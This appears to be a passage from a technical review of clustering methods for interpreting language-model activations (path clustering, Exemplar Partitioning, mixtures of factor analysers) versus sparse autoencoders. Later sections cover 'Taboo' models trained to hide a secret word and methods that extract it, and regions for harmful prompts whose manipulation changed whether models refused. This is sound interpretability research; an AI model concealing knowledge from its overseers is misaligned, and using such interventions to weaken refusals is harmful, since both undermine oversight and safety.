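| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

The patch colours are the best evidence here because they show what the images on a path have in common. Purity, which fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours became random, is weaker evidence. It is almost the same as the network's accuracy in both cases, and two clusters that only matched the network's answers would give the same result. Purity would also fall by a similar amount if the network failed for an entirely different reason.

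The second test used a network that sorts celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection by hair (bald, black, blond, brown or grey). With five clusters in the final layer and none elsewhere, faithfulness was 71 per cent. The earlier layers alone gave 78 per cent, and the full path gave 81 per cent. Using 15 clusters in the final layer brought faithfulness to about 90 per cent but tripled the number of possible paths.

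The photographs on each path suggested which features the network was using. One path for grey hair contained mostly men in formal suits, and one for blond hair contained women against warm-coloured backgrounds, including several with brown hair whom the network had classified as blond. Suits and backgrounds may have influenced the classifications, or they may only accompany certain hair colours in the photographs. Changing the background while keeping the hair the same would distinguish these possibilities, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not do this. They describe their paths as showing correlations, not causes.

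Moderate noise changed 10 per cent of the cluster assignments, while the network was still right 93 per cent of the time. The paper takes this as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. But an activation close to a cluster border can change cluster after a tiny movement that makes no difference to the network. Shifting the photographs by up to 5 per cent of their width and height lowered agreement in cluster assignments to 81 per cent, while accuracy was still 91 per cent.

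The number of possible paths grows quickly in larger networks. For a vision transformer, Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered only four layers, into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 paths. ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs followed 28,712 of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47 per cent of the photographs, so someone would have to read 1,000 descriptions to understand less than half of the data.

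Rare paths can also help detect unusual inputs. A detector based on this idea reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on each of three image collections, against 0.72 to 0.96 for the network's own confidence. It reduces each layer to six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and groups these with a Gaussian mixture instead of using the k-means paths. The number of clusters was tuned on images from a collection that also supplied one of the seven kinds of unusual input in the test.

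### Structure the model may not use

All these methods group activations by distance, but a network's later layers may not use much of what determines the distance. Interpretability researchers have raised this objection to any method that studies the activations of one layer alone. In their simplest example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. Even if the network processes the two numbers independently, the curve will appear in its activations because it was in the data. A clustering would divide the curve into segments that play no part in the computation.

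Clusters can also combine properties that the network handles separately. If the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, k-means with four clusters will probably find the four combinations. But the later layers might use colour and shape separately, and never use "red square" as a unit.

An intervention only partly answers the objection. If replacing an activation changes the output, later layers must use something in it, but the change doesn't show which part they use. Consider activations with two entries, of which later layers read only the first. Half of the activations lie near (1, 5) and half near (−1, −5). K-means finds these two groups, and the second entry accounts for 25/26 of the squared distance between them. Replacing (1, 5) with the other centroid, (−1, −5), changes the output as predicted, even though later layers ignore the second entry. Motio's two replacements have the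 same limitation, because they exchange the whole activation.

Changing only the second entry, to give (1, −5), would show that the network ignores that entry, but (1, −5) never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of intervention produce such unnatural activations. The change is harmless if it affects only directions that later layers ignore. But it can also activate normally inactive parts of the network, which may produce the behaviour the researcher expected. The intervention then appears to confirm an explanation of how the network normally works, even though the behaviour arose in a different way.

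Motio's centroids may be unnatural too. The length of a centroid of unit vectors is the average cosine between the centroid and the cluster's members. If that length were 0.5, a typical member would be about 60 degrees from the centroid's direction, which the replacement follows exactly. Keeping the original distance from the average does not change this angle.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which removed directions instead of replacing activations. For each text, the researchers found the most influential word, looked up its nearest cluster centroid and removed that centroid's direction from the vector for the whole text. This lowered a probe's accuracy by 5 to 47 per cent across four language models and three tasks, so the centroids' directions carry information about the task. The experiment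 measured only the probe's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

A more direct test is to ask whether the model responds differently to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations gradually towards a chosen direction and recorded how far they could go before a late layer changed by a set amount. They then did the same with mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the amounts of each, divided by the amount that is enough on its own, the points where the change occurs fit the curve

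x^p + y^p = 1.

The model treats a mixture like any other direction when p is 2. If p is higher, a mixture has to go further than a pure direction, which suggests that the pure directions are special to the model. Random directions gave a p of about 2. Differences between average activations for contrasting texts, such as sentences with "he" and with "she", gave about 2.3, which means that an equal mixture had to go about 5 per cent further. SAE directions gave values above 2 but below 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test cluster centroids, but the same test would apply to the difference between two centroids, since that is also a difference between average activations. They stress that getting an interpretable result by steering along a direction is not enough to show that the direction is a feature of the model.

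In 2022, researchers proposed another approach, the polytope lens, which defines regions by how the network processes the activations in them. In a network of ReLU layers, each later neuron is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, those layers together perform a single linear calculation. Each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region, or polytope, where the same calculation applies to every activation. There are far too many polytopes to list, so the researchers clustered activations and on/off patterns in GPT-2 and InceptionV1, and most of the clusters had a single theme. In InceptionV1, they also found slightly more polytope boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class.

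Most of these borders have little effect on the output individually. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations step by step from one prompt's value to another's. Hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way, but the output usually changed sharply only once. The large regions between these sharp changes seem to match differences in meaning, and untrained models don't have them. They are the best evidence so far that language models respond similarly to activations throughout each region. Moving activations between neighbouring Motio clusters in the same way would show whether the output changes at the k-means borders or elsewhere.

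## Exemplar Partitioning: regions anchored to observed activations

In Exemplar Partitioning, which Rumbelow published in May 2026, each region forms around an exemplar, an observed activation from a known piece of text. The user chooses how close two activations must be to share a region, and the number of regions follows from the data instead of being fixed in advance as in k-means.

The method is a form of leader clustering, which John Hartigan described in a 1975 book. *A distance based clustering method for arbitrary shaped clusters in large datasets* (Patra, Nandi and Viswanath, 2011) gives the usual version, in which each point joins the cluster of an existing leader if one lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a leader itself. The algorithm reads the data once and needs to store only the leaders, whereas k-means rereads the data in every round.

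### Building a dictionary

Rumbelow calls the finished set of regions a dictionary. To build one, the program centres a sample of activations and scales them to length one. It then computes the cosine distance between every pair of activations in each batch and finds the distance that p per cent of the pairs fall below. The threshold θ is the average of this distance over the batches.

Once the centre and θ are fixed, the program reads a stream of text, usually from The Pile, and compares each new activation with every existing exemplar. If the nearest exemplar lies within θ, the activation joins its region. Otherwise the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region and never moves.

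A percentile adapts to layers and models with different typical distances, but the same p can produce very different numbers of regions. With p = 1, the dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has 20,295 regions, and the one for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version has 5,796. Both numbers are far above 100, which would be enough if every exemplar had 1 per cent of the activations within reach and these neighbourhoods did not overlap. They are higher because the neighbourhoods overlap and many exemplars lie in sparse areas with few other activations nearby.

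Building stops when a batch of 16,384 activations (128 sequences of 128 tokens) produces no new exemplar. This criterion is fairly weak, so a finished dictionary can still lack rare kinds of activation. Suppose one activation in 16,384 still needed a new region. If such activations occurred independently, a batch would contain none of them 37 per cent of the time, so the program would soon stop. Yet at that rate, another 25 million activations would add about 1,500 regions, though the rate would probably fall as the gaps filled.

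Rumbelow suggests that the final number of regions might measure how many distinct regions a model uses for a subject. With the same threshold at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, chat produced 73 regions, mathematics 62 and code 42. But some of the difference could come from the stopping rule. The three builds stopped after only 40,586 to 75,530 activations, and short texts make smaller batches, which are more likely to contain nothing new.

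### Six points in two orders

In two dimensions, activations of length one lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one. Suppose A lies at 0 degrees, B at 25, C at 45, D at 150, E at 155 and F at 160, and the threshold is 30 degrees, which is a cosine distance of 0.13. Five of the 15 pairs are closer than the threshold, so p is roughly 33.

| Step | Order A, B, C, D, E, F | Order B, A, C, F, E, D |
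|---|---|---|
| 1 | A becomes an exemplar | B becomes an exemplar |
| 2 | B joins A (25° away) | A joins B (25° away) |
| 3 | C is 45° from A and becomes an exemplar | C joins B (20° away) |
| 4 | D becomes an exemplar | F becomes an exemplar |
| 5 | E joins D (5° away) | E joins F (5° away) |
| 6 | F joins D (10° away) | D joins F (10° away) |
| Result | {A, B}, {C} and {D, E, F} | {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} |

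The tight group D, E, F stays together in either order, and only its exemplar changes. The looser group A, B, C forms one region or two, depending on whether B arrives before A and C.

The first order also causes a smaller problem. B joined A's region before C was added, but B is closer to C. Looking up B in the finished dictionary therefore returns C, even though the member count and average stored for A's region include B.

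*Automatic workflow for the classification of local DNA conformations* describes a variant that avoids this dependence on order by first finding the neighbourhood of every point and then starting from the largest one. The variant requires comparing all pairs of points, so it loses the main advantage of leader clustering.

### Why the exemplars stay fixed

Rumbelow decided against representing each region by a mean that the program updates whenever an activation joins, partly because the mean may not resemble anything the model produces. *Similarity networks for classification (2014)* makes the same argument for using leaders, which cannot be "impossible centroids".

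The other reason is that moving a region's mean changes which activations can join it. Suppose points arrive on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 5, and a point joins a region if it is no more than 3 away. With fixed exemplars, 2 joins 0, but 4 is too far away and starts a second region, which 5 then joins. With a running mean, 0 and 2 average to 1, so 4 is close enough to join. The mean then moves to 2, so 5 joins too. In Rumbelow's experience, running means often drifted towards the average of all the data, and their regions took in most of the stream.

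Fixed exemplars prevent this because every member was within θ of its exemplar when it joined. The program also records each region's mean, but uses it only after the build, to summarize the members.

### Which regions survive a reshuffle

Sparse autoencoders also give different results with different random seeds, but a dictionary of regions stores enough information to estimate which parts are unreliable without a second run. Rumbelow's stability score for a region is

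D = log₁₀( |C| c² ),

where |C| is the number of members and c, the coherence, is the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if all members point in the same direction and falls as they spread out. In the example above it is 0.95 for {A, B, C} and 0.997 for {D, E, F}. A region of 1,000 members with a coherence of 0.5 scores 2.4, while one of ten members with a coherence of 0.9 scores only 0.9. The idea is that the mean of many similar vectors is hard to shift.

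To test the score, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from differently shuffled text at each of three resolutions, paired their regions one to one, and measured the cosine between the means of each pair. The rank correlation between D and this cosine was 0.67 to 0.69. Most of that correlation comes from region size, since the logarithm of the member count alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with the cosine.

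The highest-scoring fifth of regions had average cosines of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth, so the score is useful for deciding which regions to discard. But a cosine of 0.83 is an angle of 34 degrees, so even the more stable regions differ from run to run.

### Finding 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for comparing such a dictionary with other methods. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person", taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contain it, and the Gemma model under study wrote ordinary texts without it. The test texts also include harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, one might mention a bank that lends money.

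Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. Rumbelow scored each text against a region by the highest cosine between any of the text's token activations and the region's mean. The region with the best AUROC on the training texts became the detector for that concept. The results below are for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, averaged over all concepts.

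| Method | What the labelled texts were used for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to both detect and steer | Fitting | 0.965 |
| Difference between average activations | Fitting | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Fitting | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, best of 5,796 regions | Selection | 0.937 |
| Word counts, without activations | Fitting | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | Nothing | 0.921 |
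| SAE, best of 16,384 features | Selection | 0.911 |
| SAE, feature that supplied the concept | Nothing | 0.755 |

The most direct comparison is between 0.937 and 0.911, because both methods built their dictionaries without labels and then used the same labels to select an entry. The comparison is still imperfect, because the SAE learned from text resembling Gemma's own training data, while the regions came from The Pile. The regions also came from the instruction-tuned model, while the SAE was trained on the base model because no SAE for the instruction-tuned version was available. That mismatch probably put the SAE at a disadvantage.

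Counting words, without using the model at all, scores 0.931, so many of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. A lead of 0.006 over word counts is weak evidence that the regions capture anything beyond vocabulary.

Another reason for caution is that the AUROC is still 0.889 at p = 8, where the dictionary has only 226 regions and at least 275 of the 500 concepts have to share a detector. A region can do well on many concepts if it responds to something broad, such as code. It could even respond to the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the positive training texts and none of the negative ones. The hard negatives in the test set limit how much this style cue can help, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

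The benchmark also tests the region means more than the partition. A token contributes to a region's score even if it belongs to a different region, so the borders have no effect on the result. Using the exemplar as the detector instead of the mean lowers the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.832 at p = 1. A single activation reflects everything about its token and context, and averaging removes much of what is specific to it.

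The clearest advantage of Exemplar Partitioning is that it needs much less data and computation than the SAE. The dictionary with 5,796 regions used 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than the SAE's 4 billion. Comparing an activation with all the exemplars takes at most 13 million multiplications, while Gemma-2-2B needs more than a billion to produce it. Running the model also takes up most of the computation for the SAE, so total computation should fall by a similar factor.

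AxBench also tests steering, where SAEs again did worse than simple methods. *Steering LLMs? (2026)* disputes that conclusion, but Rumbelow used only the detection half of the benchmark.

### How much a region number keeps

Another test does depend on the partition. Rumbelow replaced each activation in a text with the number of its region and described the text by the share of its tokens in each region. A linear classifier then predicted labels from these shares, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Linear classifiers that instead used the full activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over each text, were right 95.9 per cent of the time.

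| Regions | Share of full-activation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

The 203 regions reduce each token from 2,304 numbers to less than 8 bits and keep 82 per cent of the accuracy, but that figure includes accuracy that guessing would also achieve. If half of the texts in each task have the label, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and the 203 regions preserve only about 62 per cent of the improvement over guessing. A dictionary a hundred times larger, with 20,295 regions, preserves about 80 per cent.

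The regions also differ from SAE features. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that score highest for each region with the 100 that most strongly activate each SAE feature. At best, about one region in five had a close counterpart among the features. A concept that one SAE feature represents could be spread over several regions, or the other way round, so the mismatch does not show which method is missing something.

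### Harmful prompts before and after instruction tuning

Because every exemplar comes from a known text, researchers can compare models whose activations have different dimensions. Rumbelow compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and 1,176 harmless ones. The dictionaries contained only the activation of each prompt's last token and were built without the labels. Afterwards, a region counted as harmful if all its members came from harmful prompts.

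| Model | Before instruction tuning | After, at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2–23% across layers | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23–53% in layers 10–14, 18% in the last layer | 100% |

These figures are the share of harmful prompts that fall in a wholly harmful region. After tuning, the best layers had about 160 regions, averaging 15 prompts each. Small regions could be wholly harmful by chance, but with random labels this would happen to a region of 15 only about once in 33,000 cases. Shuffling the labels in the base models also brought the share close to zero.

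The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so they could also differ in wording. To check this, Rumbelow used k-means to group the prompts into 161 clusters by their words and word pairs. Only 27 per cent of the harmful prompts landed in a cluster containing only harmful prompts. Vocabulary alone therefore can't account for the 99 per cent figure, although the collections may differ in other ways, such as how they phrase a request.

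The base models may still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before the last token. In an earlier experiment at layer 20, base Gemma put the last tokens of 569 of 600 prompts into a single region, but it also had a region for harmful content at earlier positions. Tuning may mainly have taught the model to carry that information forward to the last token, where the reply begins. The separation at that token could then partly reflect the coming reply, since harmful prompts lead to refusals and harmless ones to answers. Testing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses would help show how much the separation reflects harmfulness rather than the coming reply.

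Intervening on these regions changed whether both models refused, so the regions have some connection with behaviour. But the effect was much smaller at the layers with the cleanest separation than at an earlier layer. Clean separation at a layer therefore appears to be a poor guide to how much an intervention there will change behaviour.

### Matching regions between models

To match regions between Gemma and Llama, Rumbelow runs the prompt behind a Gemma region's exemplar through Llama and sees which region it falls into. Rumbelow then runs the prompt behind that Llama region's exemplar through Gemma. If it lands in the original region, the two regions match. Unlike some other methods, this doesn't require learning a translation between the two activation spaces.

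Twenty-five of 37 harmful regions completed the round trip between layer 18 of the tuned Gemma and layer 17 of the tuned Llama. When Rumbelow paired the two models' prompts at random, an average of 2.9 regions did so, and never more than 11 in 2,000 attempts. The strong match between later layers appeared only after instruction tuning. The two models therefore sort harmful requests into similar groups, though this doesn't show that they process those groups in the same way.

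### Models with a secret word

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test using a Taboo model, which is trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word does not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The researchers know the word, so they can check whether a method finds it.

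Rumbelow examined 21 such models, each with a different word. The program gave each Taboo model and its base model the same prompts and collected activations at two positions just before the reply. It then listed the regions that contained activations from the Taboo model but none from the base model. To interpret a region, it found the vocabulary tokens whose vectors were most similar to the region's direction.

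In 19 of the 21 models, at least one listed region pointed to the secret. For 17 words, including "moon" and "smile", the secret was among the region's top four tokens. For "book" and "song" the region gave only related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for "rock" and "salt", even when Rumbelow tried six other layers.

These 19 successes depend on knowing the answer, because Rumbelow picked the best region after looking for the secret in the list. A fairer test considers only the two regions with the largest excess of Taboo activations. The secret was among the top four tokens of one of them in 13 of the 21 models. For "chair", the leading region was about starting a reply, with tokens such as "Sure" and "OK". When another language model had to guess the secret, tokens from the leading region improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for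 "chair" and "flag".

The result also depends heavily on the layer. For "gold", the secret was the top token at layers 32 and 36, but it ranked about 8,000th at layer 24 and about 89,000th at layer 40. An investigator would also need the base model, which may not be available. The secrets are not especially well hidden, since Cywiński and colleagues had already extracted theirs, both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

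### Features that never get a region of their own

The method's most serious limit is that a region can only reflect whatever affects distance most. Rumbelow illustrates this with an example in which activations vary across ten colours, five languages and four grammatical forms. A difference in colour adds 9 to the squared distance between two activations, a difference in language adds 4, and a difference in grammar adds 1.

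| Threshold distance | What the members of a region share | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing in particular | 1 |
| 2.5 | Colour | 10 |
| 1.5 | Colour and language | 50 |
| 0.5 | Colour, language and grammar | 200 |

No threshold produces four regions, one for each grammatical form. Activations with the same grammar but different colours are at least 3 apart, while those that differ only in grammar are 1 apart, so any threshold loose enough to group different colours also groups different grammatical forms. Smaller regions can separate the grammatical forms, but each region is then also specific to one colour and language. An SAE could in principle avoid this by giving each grammatical form its own direction.

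Rumbelow observed the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red". At a coarse setting, the dictionary had three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer setting, it had six, one for each ordered pair of colours, but none for the colour in brackets by itself. Still finer settings split the prompts into as many as 29 regions, which matched the colour pairs much less closely. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it never had a region of its own, although it divided the regions for red and blue.

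The activations still contained information about the weaker colour. With three regions, the second-nearest exemplar was always the one for the colour in brackets, so the distances to all the exemplars contain information that is lost when only the region number is kept. AxBench scores use such graded similarities, and the concept needs to stand out on only one token in a text. A property that is always in the background, such as the tone of a whole passage, might never stand out on any token. Rumbelow concedes that finding such a property could require regions so small that the dictionary becomes difficult to read.

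## Regions with their own local directions

A region number in an exemplar dictionary identifies the region an activation lies in, but not its position within that region. Shafran and colleagues describe each activation by its region and by ten numbers that give this position. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, comes from 1990s statistics, and to their knowledge nobody had applied it to language models.

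### One cloud of points

Factor analysis describes a single cloud of points, centred on zero, by the equation

x = Wz + ε.

Here x is an activation with d entries and z is a short list of R hidden numbers called factors, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The columns of W, called loadings, are directions in activation space. The noise ε is independent for each entry of x, and its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ. It follows that x has a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with covariance

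C = WWᵀ + Ψ.

For example, if one factor has the loading (2, 1) and the noise variance is 1 in each entry, the first entry of x has variance 4 + 1 = 5, the second has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and their covariance is 2 × 1 = 2. The factor accounts for the entries rising and falling together, and the noise accounts for the remaining variance.

Principal component analysis also finds the main directions of a cloud. But Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) point out in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* that it treats every position along those directions as equally likely, however far out. It therefore doesn't give a proper probability, which a method needs to decide which of several clouds a point came from.

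### Many clouds

A mixture of factor analysers gives each region k its own mean μₖ, its own loadings Wₖ and a weight πₖ, the share of activations it expects there. All regions share the noise Ψ. The probability density of an activation is

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ), with Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ,

where N is the Gaussian density. The responsibility of region k for x is that region's share of the total:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x).

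The Gaussian density depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ). Earlier methods used Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual inputs, but computed one covariance matrix for all classes. Here each region has its own, so the same displacement from the mean can give a different distance in each region.

The best estimate of the activation's position within region k is

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ),

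and μₖ + Wₖẑ is an approximation of the activation itself.

### Two long clusters

Suppose four points form a long upper cluster with mean (1, 1.5), and four more form a long lower cluster with mean (−1, −1.5). Even if k-means starts with its centroids at these two correct means, the centroids move away. The point (−5, 1) belongs to the upper cluster but lies 6.0 from its mean and only 4.7 from the other, so k-means assigns it to the lower cluster. After two more rounds the centroids settle at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and each k-means cluster holds two points from each original cluster. The sum of squared distances, which k-means is designed to minimize, has nevertheless dropped from 162 to 60.

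Now suppose a mixture has the same two means, equal weights, the loading (4, 0) in both regions and a noise variance of 1. The variance in each region is 17 horizontally and 1 vertically, so a horizontal difference counts much less than a vertical difference of the same size.

| Point | Real cluster | k-means cluster | Responsibility of the upper region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 1) | Upper | Left | 0.92 |
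| (−1, 2) | Upper | Left | 0.997 |
| (3, 1) | Upper | Right | 0.97 |
| (7, 2) | Upper | Right | 0.999 |
| (−7, −2) | Lower | Left | 0.001 |
| (−3, −1) | Lower | Left | 0.03 |
| (1, −2) | Lower | Right | 0.003 |
| (5, −1) | Lower | Right | 0.08 |

The mixture assigns all eight points to the correct cluster and also locates each point within its cluster. For (7, 2), the factor is 4 × 6/17 = 1.41, which gives the approximation (6.65, 1.5). The first coordinate falls slightly short of 7 because the model treats part of the point's difference from the cluster mean as noise.

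The example favors the mixture because it starts with suitable loadings. In practice, training has to find the loadings and the regions together, and a poor initial division can lead to poor loadings.

### Why ten directions and not 4,096

Full covariance matrices would take up too much space, as in the probabilistic analysis of networks. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, one matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while ten loading vectors have 40,960. For 32,000 regions, the means and loadings contain about 1.4 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, they take up 2.9 gigabytes, while full matrices would take up 537.

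Each region would also have too little data to invert a full matrix, because the 100 million training activations give it only 3,125 on average. The Mahalanobis score has the same problem. The low-rank form avoids this problem because the noise gives every direction some variance. It also makes the inverse faster to compute, because a standard identity, which Ghahramani and Hinton use, replaces inverting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with inverting a 10 by 10 one.

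Comparing one activation with all 32,000 regions still takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, which is a lot for a clustering. Llama-3.1-8B itself uses only about 2 billion to produce an activation at layer 8, and about 5 billion at layer 22.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They initialized the means with k-means centroids and the loadings with random numbers, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to make the activations as probable as possible under the model. Ghahramani and Hinton had instead alternated between two steps, as k-means does. They computed the responsibilities, then solved linear equations for the means and loadings that fit them best.

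### Broad and narrow regions

Some of the regions are narrow, such as one in Llama for the word "National". Moving an activation towards that region's mean makes tokens like "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship" more likely. The region's loadings separate uses of the word; one promotes "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Congress" and "Committee". Other regions are broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction, whose loadings separate fantasy from television comedy and detective stories.

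Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 regions from every mixture and had GPT-5-mini read 25 typical passages from each to see how common each kind is. A region counted as narrow if its passages shared a token or a fixed phrase, and broad if they covered several kinds of thing under one theme. In Gemma, mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones, but in Llama most regions remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Three people labelled 29 of the regions and agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini, so the distinction seems clear enough.

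The labels for loadings are much less reliable. GPT-5-mini classified each loading by whether the 12 passages at either extreme shared a meaning or a form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Loadings in broad regions tended to be about meaning, and those in narrow regions about form. But people who labelled a sample of 58 loadings agreed only weakly with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between GPT-5-mini and these people was somewhat higher, at 0.44.

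A deeper problem with labelling loadings one at a time is that the model does not determine them. Replacing two loadings w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so every probability the model assigns also stays the same. If w₁ separated sport from politics and w₂ separated headlines from ordinary sentences, each new loading would mix the two distinctions, and the data could not show which pair was right. Only the space that the ten loadings span is well defined, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. They present their examples of single loadings as qualitative evidence, and the clearest of these may be partly due to luck.

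Related regions also tend to be neighbours. By linking each region to those with the nearest means, the researchers found groups such as one for emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. A concept that curves through activation space can appear here as a chain of flat pieces, though someone still has to identify which pieces belong together. An SAE tends to scatter such a concept over many features.

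### Two parts against many features

The mixture represents an activation almost entirely as the sum of two vectors, the mean of its region and the offset within that region, while an SAE adds up many features. Shafran and colleagues compared the methods on 50 activations each, judging which parts of each sum made sense in context and weighting the parts by length. Interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of the total length for the mixture and 29 per cent for the SAEs.

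The gap is large, but the test favoured the mixture. If a region's mean has length 8 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable mean alone gives a score of 8/11, or 73 per cent. The mean is measured from the origin, so part of its length comes from a component shared by all activations and unrelated to the region's topic. The mixture's offsets were also judged differently from SAE features. People judged an offset by whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. For SAEs, a language model checked whether a stored description of each feature fitted the passage, so a poor description could make a good feature fail.

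Reconstruction error is a cleaner comparison because it doesn't depend on human interpretation. The table gives the mean squared error per entry on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | k-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
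| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but in their results the largest mixture does better at two of the four layers. A mixture with 1,000 regions matches or slightly beats k-means with 32,000 clusters, so adding ten local directions to each region improves reconstruction at least as much as using 32 times as many clusters. However, the mixture needs 170 bits per activation to store a region number and ten 16-bit coordinates, while k-means needs only 15 for a cluster number.

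### Finding where a property is stored

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the parts, so Shafran and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests whether changing a chosen part of an activation changes the model's answer as intended. In the RAVEL tasks, the part should control one fact about an entity, such as its continent, without disturbing the others, and in the multiple-choice task (MCQA), it should control which answer position the model points to.

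Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to learn which components of an activation to change. It is both a baseline and the method for selecting SAE features or parts of the mixture. DAS, the strongest method on the benchmark, uses the labels to learn new directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
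| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

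The mixture beats the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues did not use the large mixtures described above but trained small new ones on the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. The new mixtures had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They tried two ranks for each and reported the best combination. Choosing the best result could easily explain the leads of 0.5 and 1.5 points over DAS, but it is unlikely to explain leads of 10 points or more over the SAEs.

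A control experiment further weakens the case for regions. On RAVEL, a single factor analyser, which does not divide the activations into regions, did as well as the mixture. Using only the region means also did about as well, which Shafran and colleagues take as a sign that the model stores these facts mainly in the choice of region. But the single analyser had no choice of region to use, so it seems more likely that either region means or directions alone are enough to describe such simple facts.

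On multiple choice, by contrast, the single analyser reached only 35 per cent on both models, and restricting the Gemma mixture to its means cut accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent. This is the best evidence that regions and local directions together achieve something that neither achieves alone. Multiple choice is also the task on which the mixture does worse than DBM on both models and worse than plain PCA on Llama.

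### Steering towards a centre

For steering, Shafran and colleagues went back to the large mixtures but used only the means. They replaced an activation x by

(1 − α)x + αμₖ,

where α sets how far it moves towards the mean, and let the model continue the prompt "I think that". For SAEs they added a multiple of the feature's direction. They tested 250 means or features per setting, with 8 continuations at each strength. GPT-4o-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a description of the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, at the best strength for that mean or feature.

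On Gemma, the mixture's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, though layer 8 was an exception. The mixture scored higher because its continuations matched the concept better, even though they were somewhat less fluent. At Gemma's layer 6, average fluency was 0.84 to 0.87 for the mixtures and 0.97 for the SAE.

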